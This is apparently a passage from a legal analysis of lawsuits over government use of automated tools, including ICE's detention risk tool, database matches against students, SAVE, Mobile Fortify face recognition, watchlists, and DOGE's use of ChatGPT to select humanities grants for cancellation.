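| Rated low-risk: detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

The figures do not prove that the software caused the change. Officers had detained more than half of the low-risk group even when the tool could recommend release, and they could still reject its recommendations after 2017. But the plaintiffs could win without isolating the tool's effect.

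ICE denied that it had a "no-release" policy. A senior official said that officers considered everyone individually and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges. He also said more people across the country were missing their hearings after release. ICE's lawyers added that the tool had increasingly left decisions to supervisors.

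Judge Hellerstein found these explanations inadequate because none accounted for the abrupt change around 2017. ICE had not claimed that the people it arrested suddenly became more likely to have criminal records, and other evidence showed that it was arresting more people without them. He concluded that ICE could not credibly dispute what its own data strongly showed.

ICE had not argued that a blanket policy would be lawful, so most of the legal conclusions followed from that finding. Hellerstein held that the plaintiffs would probably succeed under both the APA and the *Accardi* principle that an agency must follow its own regulations. An agency may not abandon a policy without acknowledging and explaining the change. ICE also conceded that a no-release policy would conflict with the existing rules, at least without public notice and comment. The judge did not require a written policy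 as proof of final agency action, because he could infer a policy from what ICE did.

ICE also argued that detainees had an adequate remedy because they could ask an immigration judge for bond. Hellerstein replied that a hearing weeks or months later could not undo the detention before it. According to the complaint, immigration judges granted bond to about 40 percent of the people whose requests they heard.

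The plaintiffs had also claimed a violation of due process, but Hellerstein did not decide that claim separately. Due process influenced his reasoning indirectly, as he noted that courts have connected the *Accardi* principle with basic ideas of fair play, and he treated the loss of liberty as irreparable harm. He refused to order ICE to give special weight to detainees' disabilities because the plaintiffs had no data showing that officers ignored those disabilities.

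### What happened after the injunction

In March 2020, Hellerstein ordered the New York office not to apply stricter release practices than it had used before June 6, 2017. In May he refused ICE's request to modify the order and gave it until June 5 to reconsider the people it was holding, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. ICE appealed and then withdrew the appeal.

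ICE did not restore the old tool after the injunction, and in December 2020 the plaintiffs' lawyers at the New York Civil Liberties Union went back to court. According to NYCLU (2020), an ICE witness had testified that the agency had not identified any substantive practice it needed to change and was still using the June 2017 version of the tool.

The parties settled in March 2022. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) says ICE agreed to consider release in every case, take account of vulnerabilities such as disability, and consider what a person could afford when setting bond. Officers had to document their assessments and receive training, and ICE had to report regularly to the plaintiffs' lawyers. ICE still denied ever having a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining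 Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

The reports later showed little change. Between the settlement and February 2025, the office released 0.8 percent of people and set bond for another 0.4 percent, Newsday reported. Hellerstein ruled in 2025 that ICE was violating the settlement. He ordered the agency to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

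Plaintiffs would struggle to get the 2020 injunction today. ICE had objected under section 1252(f)(1), and Hellerstein answered that he was only requiring the agency to follow the law. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of reasoning in *Aleman Gonzalez*, three months after the settlement. Section 1252(f)(1) covers the detention statute, so a new group of detainees would probably have to seek individual orders or a remedy other than a class-wide injunction.

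### Student records and a criminal database

In spring 2025, Homeland Security and the State Department used a database search to find foreign students for what they called the Student Criminal Alien Initiative. At a hearing before Judge Ana Reyes in Washington that April, officials explained that Homeland Security had run about 1.3 million names through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police forces use to share records. The search produced about 6,400 matches.

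A match did not mean that a student had committed a crime. Akshar Patel, who was studying in Texas, matched because of a reckless driving charge that prosecutors had dropped. His name was on a spreadsheet of 734 students sent to a Homeland Security official, who replied within 24 hours: "Please terminate all in SEVIS". SEVIS is the system that records whether foreign students are complying with the terms of their stay. Reyes thought the speed of the reply suggested that nobody had checked each student's record.

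The PIE News' *US court rejects Trump bid to dismiss lawsuit over visa revocations* (2026) puts the number of students affected at more than 2,000. The American Immigration Lawyers Association counted more than 4,700 records that ICE had terminated by mid-April 2025, though the database search may not have led to all of these terminations.

The search compared names and probably did not involve AI as OMB defines it. But the students' complaint that officials had treated a match as a decision would apply equally to a model's output. The case also shows why human approval may not mean much, since an official approved 734 terminations in one reply.

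Students filed scores of lawsuits, and many won temporary orders restoring their records. The government argued that terminating a record did not end a student's legal status. Several judges thought termination had serious consequences anyway, since a student without an active record may be unable to work or study. In late April the government began restoring the records, but ICE also issued a new policy allowing it to terminate a record after the State Department revokes a visa. In May, Judge Jeffrey White in California barred the government, while the case continued, from arresting or detaining affected students anywhere in the country because of the terminations.

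Most of these cases did not address the visas. A statute gives the Secretary of State discretion to revoke a visa at any time and bars judicial review of the revocation, except in a removal case where the revocation is the only ground for removal. *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes that provision in a case about student journalists and others who feared losing their visas because of their views on Israel. The government moved to dismiss that case only for lack of standing.

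On March 20, 2026, Judge Patti Saris in Boston considered the bar on district court review and mostly refused to dismiss a lawsuit by two higher education groups. The groups argued that no law allowed the State Department to revoke visas in bulk without reviewing each student's case. Relying on *McNary*, Saris wrote that they were challenging decisions made under "a broad policy" of revoking visas because of database matches, not any individual revocation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026).

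The government also argued that the court had nothing left to decide because it had restored the records. Saris disagreed, because the agency had given no assurance that it would not terminate them again and the State Department had not restored the visas. A Homeland Security spokesperson said the ruling "seeks to kneecap the President's constitutionally vested powers".

Saris's reasoning would help people challenge a policy of revoking visas whenever an AI system flags a student's posts. But the government can object that such a policy is only a series of individual revocations, which Congress shielded from court review. Saris has not decided whether the policy the groups are challenging was lawful. Even if the groups win, the State Department might be able to review the visas one at a time and revoke some of them again.

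### The suit over AI monitoring of social media

The government relied on three parts of section 1252 in the unions' suit over the monitoring of noncitizens' posts. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York focused on the unions' request for an order against "adverse immigration consequences" for speech. He argued that section 1252(b)(9) requires noncitizens to raise such objections in their own removal cases, and that section 1252(g) protects the decision to begin those cases from court review.

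He argued under section 1252(f)(1) that an order against visa revocations would interfere with removals. The provision does not cover the statute that authorizes revocations, but it does cover the one under which a revoked visa can be a ground for removal. The unions could reply that the interference with removals is only the kind of collateral effect that *Aleman Gonzalez* permits.

The government's objections are strongest against an order that would stop removal cases and weaker against the unions' requests to end the surveillance and delete its records. Most of the members had no removal case in which to raise their claims, and the Supreme Court has said that surveillance is not one of the actions section 1252(g) protects. Waiting for a removal order would also not help a member who avoids one by not speaking out.

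Judge Hellerstein's ruling that he had jurisdiction lets the unions pursue their claims, but it does not settle which orders he could issue if they win. The Supreme Court explained in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) that Section 1252(f)(1) limits a court's remedies but does not prevent it from hearing a case. The government can therefore raise the section again if the unions seek an injunction that affects removals.

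### SAVE and mistakes about citizenship

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) began as a way for agencies to check whether noncitizens qualified for public benefits. Section 1252 did little to hinder the lawsuit over SAVE's 2025 overhaul, because the plaintiffs wanted to protect personal records and voting rights rather than stop anyone's removal.

The risk of error is greatest for naturalized citizens, because Social Security may still list them as noncitizens. In October 2025 the Texas secretary of state announced that SAVE had identified 2,724 possible noncitizens among more than 18 million registered voters. Officials in Travis County found that about a quarter of the voters flagged there had already proved their citizenship to another state agency.

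A wrongly flagged citizen's options depend on who acts on the match. If a county cancels her voter registration, she would usually sue state or local officials. Federal law generally requires a state to give her a reasonable chance to produce documents before it denies or cuts her Medicaid or food assistance because of her immigration status.

If ICE uses the match to start a removal case, section 1252 does apply. A person who claims to be a citizen can ask the immigration judge to end the case. If she loses, the court of appeals must decide her claim unless the facts about her citizenship are genuinely in dispute. In that case, section 1252(b)(5) requires the court to send the question to a district judge for a new hearing.

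## Policing, face recognition and watchlists

A US citizen whom federal agents stop by mistake has no removal case, so section 1252 rarely blocks his lawsuit. His main difficulty is that the agents usually let him go within hours, so by the time he sues, there is no detention left for a judge to end.

### Why the APA rarely reaches a stop or search

The APA defines a sanction to include limits on a person's freedom, so the man agents held overnight because of a mistaken face match can argue that his detention was agency action. But setting the detention aside would not help him, because he is already home. Pratt's letter, by contrast, keeps her payments stopped until someone withdraws it.

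He might instead challenge an earlier step, such as the decision to search a database for his face. Such choices are rarely final, because they don't determine anyone's rights, and agencies have wide discretion over whom to investigate. He would have a better chance challenging a policy that told agents to arrest people based on a match, if he could prove that one existed.

Most circuits would also let him sue directly under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, even without a final agency action. Agents can generally stop someone briefly only if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest a violation. An arrest requires probable cause, which takes stronger evidence. Whichever claim he brings, he must have standing to ask for an order about future stops.

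### The future-harm rule

In 1976 Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons for a burned-out taillight. Lyons said an officer put him in a chokehold without provocation, and he passed out. He sued for damages and for an injunction against chokeholds except where a suspect threatened deadly force.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that Lyons, whom police had choked, could seek damages but not an injunction, because the past chokehold did not show that police would choke him again. To get the injunction, he would have had to show that he was likely to have another encounter with the police, and either that officers always choked the people they stopped or that the city had ordered or authorized them to do so. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that nobody could get an injunction against the practice, even though 16 people had died after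 police chokeholds since 1975, because nobody can prove in advance that the police will choke them.

The rule came up again in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025). Immigration agents had been stopping people at car washes, bus stops and similar places around Los Angeles. They repeatedly asked one of the people they stopped, a US citizen named Jason Gavidia, which hospital he was born in. A district judge barred agents in the area from stopping people based solely on apparent ethnicity, language or accent, location, type of work, or any combination of these.

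On September 8, 2025, the Supreme Court suspended her order without giving reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, relied partly on *Lyons*. He thought the plaintiffs had no good reason to expect agents to stop them unlawfully again, and certainly not soon. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, answered that the stops were part of a continuing operation that the government intended to carry on.

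*Lyons* leaves some room for plaintiffs who can show that officials authorized the conduct. The complaint in *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026) cites two preliminary rulings from late 2025 about immigration arrests without warrants. By statute, an agent can make such an arrest only with reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the agent can get a warrant. A judge in Washington found that Homeland Security had adopted a policy of arresting people on less than probable cause, which was easier to prove because the department had announced that its officers used "reasonable suspicion" to make arrests. A judge in Colorado found that ICE routinely skipped the assessment of escape risk.

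People who object to an AI tool seldom have such a public admission and must usually infer agents' instructions from individual encounters.

### How agents use Mobile Fortify

Agents use the Mobile Fortify app to scan a person's face or fingerprints with a phone. According to the State of Illinois, the app searches Homeland Security databases that include photographs of travelers at the border, records of Border Patrol arrests, and IDENT, a department-wide database that holds immigration histories. If the app finds a possible match, it can return personal and immigration information to the agent's phone. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which is suing for records about the app, says in *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify* that the app may also record the location.

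Border officials had used face recognition before, but under tighter rules. At airports and border crossings, citizens could refuse to be photographed, and Customs and Border Protection deleted the pictures of those who agreed once it had verified their identity. The State of Illinois alleges that agents using Mobile Fortify give nobody a chance to refuse, and that the department keeps every scan for 15 years, including those of citizens. A privacy document from February 2025 allowed agents to collect information with the app "regardless of citizenship or immigration status".

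It is less clear how much weight agents should give a match. A 2023 Homeland Security directive prohibited using face recognition as the sole basis for an enforcement action, but the department had rescinded it by mid-February 2025. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in October 2025 that ICE had told lawmakers it treated an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He also said an officer could disregard a person's birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was a noncitizen.

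An Oregon case raised doubts about treating any match that way. An immigration agent testified that two scans of the same handcuffed woman had produced two different names, 404 Media reported in January 2026. At least one of those names was wrong. The case does not show how often such mistakes happen, but agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to Illinois. Even one false match in every 1,000 scans would have misidentified about 100 people. As with SAVE, a match can also identify the right person but rely on a record that predates her naturalization.

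Homeland Security has called the app lawful and said that it uses a high match threshold and searches only limited immigration records. The department can also argue that a quick scan shortens mistaken stops, and one example in Illinois's complaint gives that argument some support. Agents in Chicago handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, a citizen who was walking home from the gym without identification, and put him in their car. They acknowledged his citizenship after they scanned his face.

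Agents have also used the technology on children. ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* reported on an encounter in Aurora, Illinois. According to the State of Illinois, agents there stopped two teenagers on bicycles near a high school. One, a 16-year-old, told them he was a citizen but had no school ID with him. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy.

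### The Illinois and Chicago lawsuit

Illinois and Chicago sued Homeland Security on January 12, 2026, over Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration campaign that had begun in the Chicago area four months earlier. They challenged face scanning along with warrantless arrests, tear gas and several other practices. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Files Lawsuit Against Trump Administration* (2026), the state sought, among other orders, one to end the scanning of Illinois residents.

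The plaintiffs made two APA claims about scanning. First, they argued that the department had exceeded its statutory powers. Congress has authorized it to collect biometric information at the border and, elsewhere, from noncitizens in removal proceedings, but the plaintiffs said no statute allows agents to scan people on the street without consent or individual suspicion and keep the results for 15 years. Second, they argued that the department had abandoned its earlier limits without a reasoned explanation.

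The plaintiffs described the unrestricted use of Mobile Fortify as a single policy, and therefore a final agency action, to avoid an objection that they were attacking a whole program. The February 2025 privacy document helps them because it shows that officials approved collection from anyone. The government could answer that the document describes what the app can collect and that each agent still decides when to use it. It could also rely on agents' statutory power to question anyone they believe is a noncitizen, although that power would not obviously cover someone they have no reason to suspect.

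The government moved in March to dismiss *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* for lack of jurisdiction and failure to state a claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government argued that the state and city faced no "real and immediate" threat of future harm.

Judge Sara Ellis agreed on November 30, 2026, and dismissed the case for lack of standing. Courts assess the threat as of the day a plaintiff sues, and by January 12 the operation "had largely died down" and many agents had moved to Minnesota, according to Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026). Ellis had limited agents' use of force in an earlier case, but the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, vacated that order. She wrote that the new complaint did nothing to resolve the appeals court's concerns.

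The judge did not decide whether the scanning was lawful, and she gave the plaintiffs until February 1, 2027, to file a new complaint. The Chicago Focal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) quotes her advice to focus on policies in which the plaintiffs have "a direct interest" and that agents are actively enforcing at the time of filing.

A new claim about Mobile Fortify could meet the second condition if agents still scan people in Illinois. The first condition may be harder to meet, because a state generally cannot sue the federal government just to protect its residents' rights. Illinois argues that scanning also defeats the state's own constitutional and statutory protections for biometric data.

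A resident whom agents have already scanned would have a more direct interest, but *Lyons* would make it hard for her to get an order against future scans. She could instead ask the court to order her record deleted. The department keeps that record after the agents leave, so her injury does not depend on another stop. The government would reply, citing *TransUnion*, that a record in its own files harms nobody until someone uses it.

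### The observers in Maine

In a Maine class action, people who watch or film immigration agents allege that agents used phones capable of face recognition and license plate scanning to identify them, according to Biometric Update's *class action challenges dhs use of facial recognition against protesters*.

If agents recorded observers in a database, the observers could face consequences after the original encounter. Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court records from the case show how ICE's data about a person can reach the systems that Customs and Border Protection uses for screening. An observer who could show that her database record would lead officers to question her whenever she returned from abroad would have a better answer to *Lyons* than someone who feared a chance encounter with officers on the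 street.

The Privacy Act may also help citizens and permanent residents in her position. It generally bars an agency from keeping records of how they exercise First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record is pertinent to authorized law enforcement. The government would probably invoke the law enforcement exception, arguing that it was recording interference with its officers. Whether the exception applied would depend on what each observer had done.

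### Arrests based on database searches

*Gonzalez v. ICE* shows what it takes to prove that a government data system is too unreliable to justify an arrest. When local police book someone into jail, they send the person's fingerprints to the FBI, which shares them with Homeland Security. This can trigger an automated search of immigration databases. Staff at an ICE center in California used the results to decide whether to issue a detainer, a request that the jail hold the person for up to 48 hours after they would otherwise be released.

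Gerardo Gonzalez, a US citizen in a Los Angeles jail, sued in 2013 while he was under an ICE detainer. ICE withdrew the detainer soon afterward, but the Ninth Circuit later held that he had standing and could represent a class because he faced a real threat of detention when he sued.

The trial evidence included 12,797 detainers that the center had issued between May 2015 and February 2016. ICE had lifted 771 of them, or 6 percent, because the person was a citizen (42 cases) or otherwise not removable. These figures count only the mistakes that ICE discovered, so the true error rate was probably higher. But probable cause does not require certainty, so a 6 percent error rate would not necessarily make the other detainers unlawful.

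How staff interpreted the databases was also a problem. They could infer from a foreign birthplace and no record of lawful entry that someone was in the country unlawfully. But sometimes a record is missing only because no agency created one. For example, people who become citizens automatically as children, when a parent naturalizes, may never apply for a document that would put their citizenship in a federal database.

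In September 2019 Judge André Birotte ruled that the databases were not reliable enough to establish probable cause on their own, and he later barred the center from relying solely on them. The Ninth Circuit vacated that injunction in 2020. It accepted that systematic errors can make a database too unreliable to support an arrest, but it found mistakes in Birotte's assessment of the databases and sent the question back to him. The court also held that the bar on class-wide immigration injunctions did not apply, because the detainer statute is outside the part of the code that the bar covers.

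The appeals court also agreed with the plaintiffs that people held on detainers are entitled to a prompt review of probable cause by a neutral official. The parties later settled, and ICE agreed that an officer not involved in the original decision would review the center's detainers.

Anyone challenging arrests based on Mobile Fortify would need similar evidence. A laboratory test of the matching software would not be enough, because the app combines a face match with records that may be wrong. The plaintiff would want to know how often agents detained someone after a match and then released her on learning that she was a citizen. The calculation in *Gonzalez* was possible because ICE had recorded why it lifted detainers. If agents let people go on the street without recording the mistake, nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for the app.

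### Watchlists and the court that can hear the case

Courts have dealt with terrorist watchlists for much longer than with AI tools. An FBI-run office, now called the Threat Screening Center, manages the main list, which is made up of names that other agencies nominate. In 2017 it contained about 1.2 million people, including roughly 4,600 US citizens and permanent residents. A smaller group is on the No Fly List and cannot board flights to, from, within or over the United States. Officials rather than an AI system decide whom to list, but people on a watchlist, like people given a hidden risk score, may face lasting consequences without knowing what evidence the government used.

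In *Latif v. Holder*, a group of citizens and permanent residents sued in Oregon after airlines refused to let them board. The government argued that they were in the wrong court. Under 49 U.S.C. § 46110, a person challenging certain orders on aviation or aviation security must go directly to a federal court of appeals within 60 days. The statute covers orders of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), so the challenge to airport body scanners went directly to the D.C. Circuit.

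The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2012 that the travelers could sue in district court. TSA handled complaints, but the screening center decided who stayed on the list, and section 46110 did not cover the center's decisions. A court of appeals reviewing TSA's response could not have ordered the center to remove anyone.

In 2014, after the case returned to the district court, Judge Anna Brown held that the government's complaint process violated due process and the APA, partly because people could not learn whether or why they were on the No Fly List. Under a revised process, the government then began telling citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list and, where it considered this possible, giving them an unclassified summary of the reasons. It also gave the head of TSA the final decision on whether to keep them on the list.

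In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that, because of the last change, the remaining plaintiffs could not argue in district court that the government had no adequate basis for listing them, since those claims now challenged TSA orders. It also rejected their arguments that the criteria were too vague and the revised process was unfair.

Changing who signs the final decision can therefore move a claim to another court. In a district court, plaintiffs may be able to demand documents and question witnesses, as they did in *Gonzalez*. A court of appeals normally relies on the record the agency provides and must accept TSA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. If TSA used a model to decide who could fly and issued the refusals as orders, passengers who wanted to examine the model's error rates would face the same limits.

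In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), 23 citizens said their placement on the larger list had led to long searches, questioning and, in some cases, handcuffs when they traveled. A district judge ruled for them, but the Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that these burdens had not taken away a liberty interest that due process protects. A listing that delays travelers may therefore be harder to challenge than one that stops them from flying.

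### When the government removes a name

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, was visiting Sudan when two FBI agents told him he was on the No Fly List. According to Fikre, they questioned him about his mosque and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He refused. He sued in 2013. In 2016 the government took him off the list and argued that this made the case moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide.

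In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let Fikre's case continue. A defendant who stops the challenged conduct must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume. Otherwise, a defendant could stop when sued and start again after the dismissal. An official had declared that the government would not relist Fikre "based on the currently available information". Justice Gorsuch noted that the declaration did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque.

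The ruling would help someone who sues an agency over a face scan or risk score that the agency then deletes. The agency would have to do more than correct her record, especially if it still used the system that produced the mistake. Two concurring justices stressed that the government might be able to meet its burden without revealing classified information. An agency could try to meet that burden by abandoning the tool or changing the rule that had affected her.

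*Fikre* also shows why filing dates matter so much in policing cases. Fikre was on the list when he sued, so the government had to prove that the threat had ended, whereas Illinois sued after the operation had wound down and so had to prove that the threat still existed. In a footnote quoted by Raw Story, Judge Ellis observed that the government had not argued mootness, "likely because of the high burden" it would have faced.

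### Criminal defendants and local police

A criminal defendant does not need a waiver of immunity or a final agency action, because the government brought the case. He can ask the judge to exclude evidence from an unlawful stop and to order prosecutors to disclose how they obtained a face match. But exclusion does not help someone whom agents release without charge, and under *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) it generally does not apply in removal proceedings. Someone arrested by local police can sue the officers for damages under section 1983, and also the city if its policy caused the violation.

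In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed such a suit against a detective who had allegedly relied only on face recognition to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a check fraud suspect. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that the judge said the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At that stage of the case, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officers who have not violated clearly established law. The man whom federal agents held overnight could cite the ruling's reasoning about probable cause. However, he could not use section 1983 against agents acting under federal law, so he would usually have to rely on the Federal Tort Claims Act.

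Cushing (2026), in *border patrol*, quotes a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial activity and other data, then send tips to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), an officer who sees a traffic violation may stop the driver even if he really wants to investigate something else. A driver stopped for speeding might therefore have no Fourth Amendment claim over the stop itself and no reason to suspect that a federal analysis of her bank records led to it.

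## Reasons and records when a model shaped the decision

A plaintiff who gets past the threshold questions must still show that the agency acted unlawfully. In an APA case, she usually argues that the decision was arbitrary and capricious. The judge compares the agency's stated reasons with the administrative record, but a model that shaped the decision may not appear in either.

### The duty to give reasons

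The modern test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, then repealed the requirement because carmakers planned to install automatic belts that drivers could detach and leave off. The Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, which would have avoided the problem with detachable belts.

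Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. Its decision fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It also fails if its conclusion is too implausible to count as a difference of opinion. If the model confused Pratt with another woman of the same name, and the employee overlooked the different Social Security numbers in the two records, the agency would have ignored an important part of the problem.

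An agency must also defend its decision in court using the reasons it gave when it acted. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its preferred stock during a reorganization, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert it on the same terms as other holders. The commission said principles of fairness from earlier court decisions required the refusal. The Supreme Court disagreed and would not uphold the order on other grounds. The commission then reconsidered, reached the same result for new reasons based on its own experience, and won in 1947.

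If Social Security's lawyers discover after Pratt sues that she also failed to report a part-time job, they cannot use the job to defend a decision based on mismatched records. To rely on the job, the agency would have to start again. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, draws on a 2020 Supreme Court decision to explain that an agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not supply a new one.

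That line is hard to apply to a score. An analyst could rerun the model during the lawsuit and report which of Pratt's records raised her score. The agency would call this elaboration. Pratt could answer that nobody at the agency knew those details when it stopped her benefit, so they cannot have been anyone's reason for stopping it.

The stated reason must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help the Justice Department enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could support adding the question, but held, five to four, that his explanation was contrived and sent the decision back. An agency would risk the same objection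 if it said trained employees had assessed every file when they had only confirmed the model's flags.

### The record that already exists

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a highway through a Memphis park that the Transportation Secretary had approved without formal findings. The government defended the approval with affidavits that officials wrote for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected these as after-the-fact justifications and ordered review of the full record that was before the Secretary when he decided.

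*Camp v. Pitts* (1973) applied the same rule to a bank regulator who had refused to approve a new bank. The regulator's short letter said the town did not need another bank, and a judge could not hold a trial on that question. If a letter explains too little for a court to review the decision, the judge should normally ask the agency for a fuller explanation. Pratt's letter explains less than the one in *Camp* because "inconsistent information" does not identify which information was inconsistent, or with what.

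The record includes material that decision-makers considered indirectly, which helps Pratt if the employee read only a summary based on the model's output. But agencies compile their own records, and in a Social Security case the administrative law judge usually makes the final decision, not the employee who wrote the letter. If the judge never saw the flag and relied on Pratt's bank statements, the agency can argue that the model played no part in the decision under review.

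### Why courts hesitate to look further

Courts presume that officials have acted properly unless a plaintiff produces clear evidence otherwise. Many judges likewise presume that the record is complete, so a plaintiff who thinks something is missing needs specific grounds for saying so.

Courts also rarely let plaintiffs question officials about how they reached their decisions. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the Agriculture Secretary about how he studied the file and consulted his staff before setting rates at the Kansas City stockyards. The Supreme Court compared him to a judge and said he should never have had to testify. *Overton Park* allows such questions after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior, or where an agency made no formal findings and testimony may be the only way to learn its reasons.

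For similar reasons, agencies usually keep internal deliberations out of the record, as the D.C. Circuit allowed in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019). An agency might compare a model's output to a staff memo recommending a result. Pratt could reply that the rule protects employees' ability to speak frankly, and that a model's output does not change because a judge may read it. The log she requests would also not reveal the employee's private thinking.

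Under *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes but left this kind of deference in place. An agency could argue that choosing a fraud model and setting the score that triggers a flag require the same expert judgment.

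Courts limit their deference to an agency's model when the agency's own data contradict it. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), the agency had used a laboratory test to predict how much toxic material would leak from treated aluminum waste. Measurements at the disposal site showed that the test was badly wrong. The D.C. Circuit held that the agency could not keep relying on a test that bore no rational relationship to actual conditions there. A plaintiff would have a similar argument if Social Security knew that most of the people its model flagged were eligible but still treated a flag as strong evidence of ineligibility. And if the agency bought the model without testing it, a judge may find no expert judgment to defer to.

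### How DOGE chose the humanities grants

*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon's May 2026 ruling on the humanities grants, describes a chatbot's part in federal decisions in unusual detail.

In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding work on DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On March 12, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the endowment's leaders. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

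Fox then looked for more grants to end among those that staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, all in less than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

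The answers went into a spreadsheet, which included these:

| Project | Answer | ChatGPT's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Digitizing radio recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes DEI |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | The work celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes | Yes | The industry swayed local officials, "#DEI" |
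| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction | Yes | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | Yes | The project would "uplift and recognize" their contributions |
| War literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | "This initiative focuses on veterans" |

Fox copied the rationales into the lists from which DOGE chose grants to cancel. Those lists eventually contained about 1,477 grants. Only about 40 awards from the Biden years survived, many of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McMahon found that 1,057 grants lost their funding because officials had marked them as DEI. The other canceled grants at issue were awarded by the Biden administration, but nobody had marked them as DEI.

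Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel, and agreed that some of the rationales did not make sense. On April 1, he emailed Fox that grants should continue where the rationale showed no DEI component, but added that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

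DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, put McDonald's name on them and sent them from an account outside the endowment. One version said the endowment was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a scholar who received it could not tell from it how the decision to end her grant had been made.

### From 27 documents to thousands

The government first gave the court an administrative record of 27 documents, all from the endowment's own files. The documents did not show who had selected the grants or by what criteria, or that anyone had used keyword searches or AI.

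On December 18, 2025, McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record and ordered the government to hand over internal DOGE data, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Four days later, McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, repeated that the record was "far from complete" and found that the government had not reviewed the files of everyone involved in good faith. The order gave the government until January 16 to produce the missing documents and until January 30 to make four officials available for questioning under oath, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026).

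The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the spreadsheets. McMahon thought they showed that the government had misrepresented the original record as complete. Relying on *Department of Commerce*, she explained that she had looked beyond the first 27 documents because a judge who reviews only what an agency chooses to reveal cannot tell whether its stated reason is the real one.

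Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The plaintiffs asked McMahon to penalize the government for losing those messages. She criticized the officials' record-keeping but refused, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit.

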